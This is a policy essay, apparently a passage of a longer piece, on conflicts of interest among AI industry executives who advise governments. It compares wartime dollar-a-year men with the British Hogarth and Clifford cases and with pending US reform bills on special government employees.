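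On 21 November the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House planned to make far less use of special government employees. Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff, had told associates he wanted to wind down the practice. Several prominent such employees had left in recent weeks or were about to leave, according to extracts in Political Wire's *White House Trims Special Status for Private Sector Aides* (2026).

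A White House official told the Journal that Miller wanted to put full-time staff first and stop what he considered abuse of the status, according to Raw Story's *Stephen Miller cracks down on White House cash loophole* (2026). His wife, Katie Miller, had drawn criticism in 2025 for advising private clients while she held the status, though she said she had taken leave from her communications firm. Miller also began to require prior approval for meetings with lobbyists about the administration's policies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stephen Miller tightens White House rules on lobbyist access*. Together, the changes suggest that he wanted more control over who could influence policy, which would be reason enough to make them even if he had no interest in ethics law.

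Watchdog groups had wanted a more permanent change. After the Times investigation, a Public Citizen statement carried by Common Dreams called for Sacks to resign and for Congress to reform or abolish the status. Miller's plan doesn't change the law, so a later chief of staff could go back to using the status freely. Two people familiar with the plan told the Journal that the White House would keep the status for some appointments.

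## Safeguards for AI executives who advise governments

Only Congress could make Miller's change permanent. It has plenty of evidence from two world wars about what rules for executives on loan from industry can achieve. But the executives of 1942 did a different job in different industries, and some of the rules that worked for them would have little effect on AI executives.

### How far the wartime comparison holds

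Nelson's best protection against steering contracts was to leave them to the army and navy. An adviser from an AI developer may instead help decide which tests his own company's product must pass before it goes on sale, and there is no obvious separate department to which he could leave that decision.

The board's limitation orders were also rules for whole industries, and Nelson's recusal rule did not cover them, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. This omission matters even more for AI advisers, who probably spend more of their time on general rules. Renegotiation hardly applies to AI. The government could take back an excessive profit on shells because it had bought the shells, but it has no similar claim on what a developer earns by releasing a model six months earlier under a lenient rule.

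Wartime service also had a natural end. Nobody can say when governments will stop needing advice on AI, so an arrangement that people tolerated for three years could last for decades. The Korean War provision for unpaid executives is still in the U.S. Code 76 years later. The board's salaried officials had learned much of the work by 1944, and a government that trains AI specialists now would benefit from them for much longer than the board did.

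An executive at a private AI developer may also find it harder to sell her shares than Charles Erwin Wilson did, who could sell his General Motors stock on any trading day. She may need the company's permission or have to wait until it arranges a sale, and some of her stock units may not have vested. The Truman Committee wanted the government to pay the dollar-a-year men itself, but replacing an AI executive's salary would leave most of her fortune dependent on the company's value.

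The shortage of independent experts is harder to assess, because the companies have a reason to exaggerate it. Still, plenty of engineers outside the copper companies understood copper, while a company may keep a new AI model internal for months, when no outsider can examine it. This strengthens the case for borrowing the company's people but also makes borrowing them riskier, since few others can contradict them. Officials had the same problem in 1941, when Alcoa was the only producer they could ask about aluminium. It helped that the government also employed economists such as Stacy May and Robert Nathan, who could do the calculations without a company's help, and this is probably the wartime lesson that fits AI best.

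### Selling the stake

Divestiture should be the first choice for anyone who runs AI policy because it removes a financial conflict instead of managing it. The adviser bears the cost, which American tax law makes higher for temporary officials than for permanent ones.

A regular official who has to sell shares can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture. If she puts the proceeds into Treasury securities or approved diversified funds within 60 days, she owes no capital gains tax until she sells the new investments. Special government employees are not eligible. If an adviser in that category had to sell $10 million of shares to take a job lasting a few months, and the shares had cost her almost nothing, she would owe about $2.4 million at once at the top federal rate of 23.8 per cent.

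Congress could extend the deferral to temporary officials who sell everything. The public would get an adviser without a stake and would lose little. If she held the new investments until she died, her heirs might never pay tax on the gain, but she could have done the same with the original shares. Some people would still call this a tax break for the rich. The deferral would not help with unvested units, which the tax authorities treat as pay when they vest. The company could pay her for those when she left. The Congressional Research Service notes that, under existing regulations, an "extraordinary payment" of this kind can require an official to stay out of specific cases involving the company that paid it.

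Britain dealt with private shares differently. In June 2023 Ian Hogarth, a venture capital investor, became chair of the government taskforce that later turned into the AI Security Institute. He held stakes in four companies within its scope, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). He sold his stakes in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth, in Stability AI. He also sold a stake in Faculty, another AI company, although the department had not counted it as a conflict.

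The department based the price of these sales on the shares' value on the date he became chair, regardless of when he sold them. If a £1 million stake had tripled in value before he found a buyer, he would still have received £1 million. He therefore had nothing to gain from his own decisions while the sales were pending, which matters because private shares can take months to sell. Anthropic's value rose several-fold over the next two years, so the condition may have cost him a lot of money. One weakness is that the buyer gets the other £2 million, and the buyer could be a friend of the seller. The declaration does not name the buyers.

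Hogarth remained a general partner at his investment firm, Plural, but agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, and not to share non-public information with outside interests. These restrictions on his private work limit the misuse of inside information, which Sacks's published waivers largely did not address. Hogarth also recused himself from government purchases involving companies in which he had a stake.

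The public could not read any of this for more than a year. When a House of Lords committee asked about Hogarth's conflicts of interest in 2023, the department's top civil servant, Sarah Munby (2023), replied that the signed agreement was commercially sensitive and offered a summary instead. The department first published his interests on 18 October 2024, 16 months after he started (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, 2024). Hogarth's terms were stricter than Sacks's, but outsiders had to rely on the department's account of them.

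Many founders would refuse such terms, and the government would lose some well-informed advisers. It could still draw on some of their knowledge, because a founder who keeps her shares can answer officials' questions openly as the head of her company.

Congress has occasionally required divestiture in the law that sets up a particular regulator, and it could do the same for AI. A recent cryptocurrency bill is one model. *Trump agrees to new bipartisan ethics provision in massive crypto bill* (Kim, 2026) reports that, according to a Republican aide in September 2026, a new draft would require officials to sell any "significant" interest in a cryptocurrency issuer or put it in a blind trust. State attorneys general would help enforce the ethics rules, so enforcement would not depend only on a Justice Department that answers to the president. White House officials had worried privately that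 Democratic attorneys general would use this power as a political weapon, and Republican ones could do the same.

A blind trust would do little to prevent a conflict of interest for an executive whose wealth is in one AI developer, because she would know what the trust held until the trustee managed to sell it.

### When the conflict covers the whole field

Recusal suits an adviser whose stake affects only a small part of the job. The head of a frontier AI developer who advises on AI may have a stake in nearly every question the job covers, so recusal could leave little to advise on.

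Britain tried to manage a conflict of this kind in 2026. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research. On 31 July officials learned that he planned to join Anthropic. They concluded that he could keep both posts if he stayed out of decisions that could benefit the company, according to a letter from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026). The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that ARIA was already paying Anthropic for a commercial licence. Anthropic said Clifford had played no part in the commercial discussions, and nobody has accused him of acting improperly.

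The public heard about the job on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that the overlap was a clear conflict of interest. On 6 September Clifford decided to step down from ARIA. The arrangements that officials had spent August working out lasted less than a week once outsiders could object. They may have been weak, or may only have looked bad, but officials could have found out by publishing the plan before he took the job.

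Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, but on tighter terms. He had to keep out of any decision on the wider AI sector that might give Anthropic a "disproportionate benefit". This rule went further than Nelson's because it covered general decisions as well as the company's own business. But it still let Clifford work on measures that helped every AI developer equally, and someone had to judge what counted as disproportionate. Cheaper computing power, for example, would help all developers but would be worth most to the biggest buyers.

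Another term barred ARIA from agreeing to any partnership with Anthropic while Clifford remained. This was easier to enforce because nobody had to work out whether he had influenced a deal. ARIA could accept this ban for two months, but the American government could hardly stop dealing with OpenAI because one of the company's executives was advising the Commerce Department.

Onwurah had also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict of interest too great for recusal to resolve. McDonald's reply described the safeguards in this case but did not set a general limit. A reasonable limit would be that nobody should hold a post if recusal would remove its main duties. An executive excluded by that limit could still brief officials on the facts and leave before they discuss what to do.

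In the United States, the most important gap is for broad policy. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury have proposed a bill to narrow it. Under the *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025* (Warren and Stansbury, 2025), a temporary official would have to resolve a conflict over a distinct part of a larger project if that part alone would count as a particular matter. If an adviser were helping to write a national AI strategy with a chapter that would protect frontier developers from lawsuits, her lawyers could argue today that the strategy as a whole is too broad for the criminal conflict-of-interest rule to apply. Under the bill, she could still work on a chapter about schools but not on the one about lawsuits.

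### Waivers, days and drafts

The SEER Act would also require the Office of Government Ethics to concur in most waivers, so the office that wants the adviser would no longer have the final say. The public could read these waivers. Warren and Stansbury argue that agencies are now more lenient in granting waivers to temporary officials than to others, even where the legal test is the same.

The ethics office is a weak safeguard, though, because the president can dismiss its director, as Trump did in 2025. If waivers took effect only some days after publication, oversight would depend less on the office's willingness to resist the president. With such a delay, senators and reporters could have questioned Sacks's AI waiver before the chip export decisions it may have covered.

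Current rules already require well-paid officials to publish their finances, though candidates may object to doing so. Anita Dunn, an adviser to President Biden, drew criticism because her salary was low enough that her financial report might stay confidential. The bill would make most confidential reports public, except those of junior staff and ordinary advisory committee members.

The *Special Government Employees Transparency Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Ben Ray Luján and seven other Democrats, would end an adviser's special government employee status after 130 days of work in any 365-day period, regardless of how many days the agency had estimated. Any substantive work would count as a full day, including brief reading that unpaid advisers don't currently have to count. Purely administrative tasks would count only if they took more than an hour.

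Under a strict limit, the government could lose an adviser in the middle of a crisis. The bill partly addresses this by letting her stay as a regular official and giving the agency 30 days to classify her new position. She would then come under the ban on outside pay and would have to choose between the government and her company. It is fair to ask this of someone who has already worked for the government for half a working year.

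But the number of days an adviser works is a crude measure of influence. Adolphe Wenzell did some of his most troubling work on one flight to New York. Hogarth's last term as chair was for only ten days a year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, and he still had to deal with his shares. A firm limit stops a temporary post from becoming a permanent one on easier terms, but it doesn't make the adviser impartial on the days she works.

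Governments could also bar an adviser from drafting rules for her own company's products. She could explain how developers test a model, and officials with no stake would write the text. But an official who does not know how companies train models might set a threshold that a company can dodge by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. To catch such mistakes, the government could show the draft to her, her rivals and outside researchers at the same time, and publish each response. American agencies already do roughly this with most formal regulations, but they did not do it with the August 2026 testing framework.

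A bar on official advisers would not have applied to the September accord, because Zuckerberg drafted it as the head of Meta. Officials could make such drafting public by publishing any text that a company proposes to them. Companies might then make suggestions by telephone instead, though it would be hard to dictate a whole accord that way.

### Panels and the way back to industry

The best way to counter an industry outlook on an advisory panel is to balance its membership, but current law lets agencies decide what balance means. Congress could instead require that no more than a third of a panel on AI have a financial interest in AI developers, and count a professor's start-up as such an interest along with a chief executive's shares. This limit would probably have changed the membership of Trump's science council considerably.

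Executives would speak less freely if the minutes were public, and some discussions of dangerous capabilities should stay closed. A panel on AI could instead publish summaries of who attended, what question they discussed and what each side recommended, much as the War Production Board circulated summaries. The panel could keep the technical details of an attack out of the record.

The SEER Act would do little about ordinary members of advisory committees. Warren and Stansbury estimate that about 97 per cent of the roughly 40,000 special government employees sit on such committees. The bill mainly targets the remaining 1,200 or so, who include seasonal workers. But it would hold committee chairs and vice-chairs to the stricter test for waivers, on the reasonable ground that they have more say than other members. Under the bill, Eric Schmidt would have had to meet that test as chairman of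 the Defense Innovation Board whenever his shares required a waiver.

Limits on returning to industry apply after an adviser leaves government. Clifford told a House of Commons committee in 2023 that he was going back to "private sector life" after representing the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at an AI summit. The next summer he led a review that produced the government's plan for AI, working four to eight days a month. His job at Anthropic is to deal with governments outside North America, including the one he used to advise. Sunak has also taken a role at Anthropic. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told the Guardian that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy into a company can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution.

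A long ban would deter people in mid-career, especially from a few weeks' work in a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly. A narrower ban would let a former adviser join any company but bar her from dealing with her old government for a year or two. Under that rule, Clifford could have worked at Anthropic on almost anything except relations with Britain. In the United States, voluntary pledges used to supplement the statutory limits, but Trump has issued none for his second term, according to a letter from Warren and other lawmakers.

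A cooling-off period also offers little protection when an adviser never leaves her company. She takes what she learns in government back to the office every week, so the government has to control what she sees.

### Needing fewer executives

Governments can avoid some of these problems by employing people who understand AI. Britain's AI Security Institute exists partly for this. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in January 2026 that its role was to build an evidence base on AI's risks so that the government could prepare for them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its staff can test a company's claim that a model is safe, rather than rely on another company's executive to assess it.

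An institute of this kind cannot match the companies' pay, and some of its staff will leave to work for them. But it needs specialists who can write and run tests, who are easier to find than people who have run a frontier developer, and it keeps their tests and results when they leave. Britain did bring in Hogarth and Clifford temporarily to help start its institute, which suggests that a short appointment from industry can be worthwhile when its purpose is to build something that makes later ones unnecessary.

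Access is a more serious problem. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, and people in Britain feared that only Washington would get to review such models. A company may have good reasons to limit who handles an unreleased model. But if testing is voluntary, officials may lose their own source of evidence just when they disagree with a developer, and have to rely on what the developer tells them.

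A government could pass a law requiring developers to give its institute access to their models, or it could refuse to buy models that the institute had not tested. The US government has far more leverage than the British government, because it is a larger customer and the main American developers are within its jurisdiction. Smaller countries could pool their testing and their purchasing power.

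Independent evaluators can do similar work from inside a company. With access to internal records and staff, they can learn how a model behaved during training, which a test of the finished product may not reveal. The White House accord also calls for outside auditors. The danger is that an evaluator the company chooses and pays will want to be invited back. A public body could choose the evaluator from an approved list, collect the fee from the company, and guarantee that the findings reach the government even if the published version omits trade secrets.

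Officials would still need to hear from executives. An evaluator can report that a model helps people break into computers, but may not know how much a six-month delay would cost or whether rivals would use the time to catch up. Executives can give their estimates as witnesses for their companies, and officials can discount those estimates because the companies have a stake in the decision.

### The bills in Congress

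The third reform bill, the *Ban on Self-Interested Contracting Act* (2025), deals with steering. It would make it a crime for a special government employee to seek or accept an award of more than $1 million a year from the agency that employs him. An award to his company would count only if he helped win or carry out the work, or if he received pay traceable to it.

| Bill | Main changes | Advisory committee members | Referred to committee |
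|---|---|---|---|
| Special Government Employees Transparency Act | Ends the status after 130 days; opens financial reports; lists advisers in a public database | Day limit applies, but not the publicity rules | 27 March 2025 |
| SEER Act | Most ordinary ethics rules from day 61; outside approval of waivers; public count of days | Largely exempt, except chairs and vice-chairs | 10 April 2025 |
| Ban on Self-Interested Contracting Act | Bars large awards from the adviser's own agency; public count of days | Exempt | 11 December 2025 |

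The contracting bill is narrower than its name suggests. It would not have covered SpaceX's contracts with NASA or the Pentagon, because Musk worked for the White House. The SEER Act would go further by barring anyone who owns or leads a billion-dollar company from communicating officially with agencies that regulate the company, have contracts with it or are taking enforcement action against it. The heads of the large AI developers could then hardly serve as individual advisers, since so many agencies buy their products. The government would lose some useful advice, but people with that much at stake are better placed to give it as outsiders.

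None of the bills seems to have left committee. PolicySoup's *SEER Act 2025* lists the Senate version as still in committee, Congress Docket's *Special Government Employees Transparency Act of 2025* shows no action on that bill after its referral, and U.S. Congress records show none on the contracting bill. Democrats introduced all three while Republicans controlled both chambers, and the bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers and can reintroduce them, but they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

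Stricter rules for special government employees can also push advisers into roles outside that category. Warren and Stansbury point to Carl Icahn, an investor who advised Trump in his first term, and Moncef Slaoui, who led the federal effort to develop a COVID-19 vaccine. They say that both should have been special government employees, but the government classified neither as an employee. If a reform covered only people with the formal title, a billionaire reluctant to follow the rules and the officials who wanted his advice would have a good reason to avoid giving him that title.

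### Who can check

Someone outside the appointing office needs to notice when people break the rules. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can read an agency's files and question its staff. Warren and her colleagues wrote to 16 of them about lobbyists who had joined the administration. But the White House has no inspector general, so none could examine Sacks's calendar. Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general within a week of returning to office.

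The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, could review how agencies use temporary advisers. Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to lead it for 15 years. Ueland has promised to oversee the administration he helped run, according to Government Executive. He may well do so, but his first audits would cover decisions that he and his recent colleagues made.

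Congressional committees have the strongest tool, the subpoena. The Truman Committee used it to get records from companies as well as officials, and a modern committee might learn more about AI policy talks from OpenAI's emails than from the White House's.

On 20 November 2026, two and a half weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trump signed an executive order that makes it harder for Congress to get information from federal contractors. Contractors must notify the White House of any congressional request about their work or communications with the executive branch (Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*). They must also withhold anything the White House or an agency decides is covered by executive privilege, which lets presidents keep some communications confidential. Companies that disobey could lose their contracts and their right to bid for new ones,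 although agencies must consider what penalty is appropriate. The order also covers subcontractors (ABC News, 2026, *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House*).

Suppose a House committee asks OpenAI, which has a Pentagon contract, for its messages to officials about the unpublished testing framework. If OpenAI hands over a message that the White House calls privileged, it risks losing the contract. If it refuses, the committee could seek to hold it in contempt. *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the choice as one between "an existential risk to their business today and contempt proceedings tomorrow". Most companies would probably protect the contract, because they could lose it sooner than they could be held in contempt.

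Presidents have a legitimate interest in confidential advice, and a contractor may hold sensitive government papers that it should not release. But the White House would decide what to withhold about its own dealings with the company. Lawmakers can challenge a claim of privilege in court, and a judge might well doubt that a developer lobbying for a lenient rule was giving the president confidential advice. Such cases can take years, and by then the rule could be in force and the adviser back at her company.

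The order is aimed at companies and does not seem to stop an engineer from writing to a committee on her own, as the Carnegie-Illinois foreman did. But in his case, the investigators still needed the company's records.
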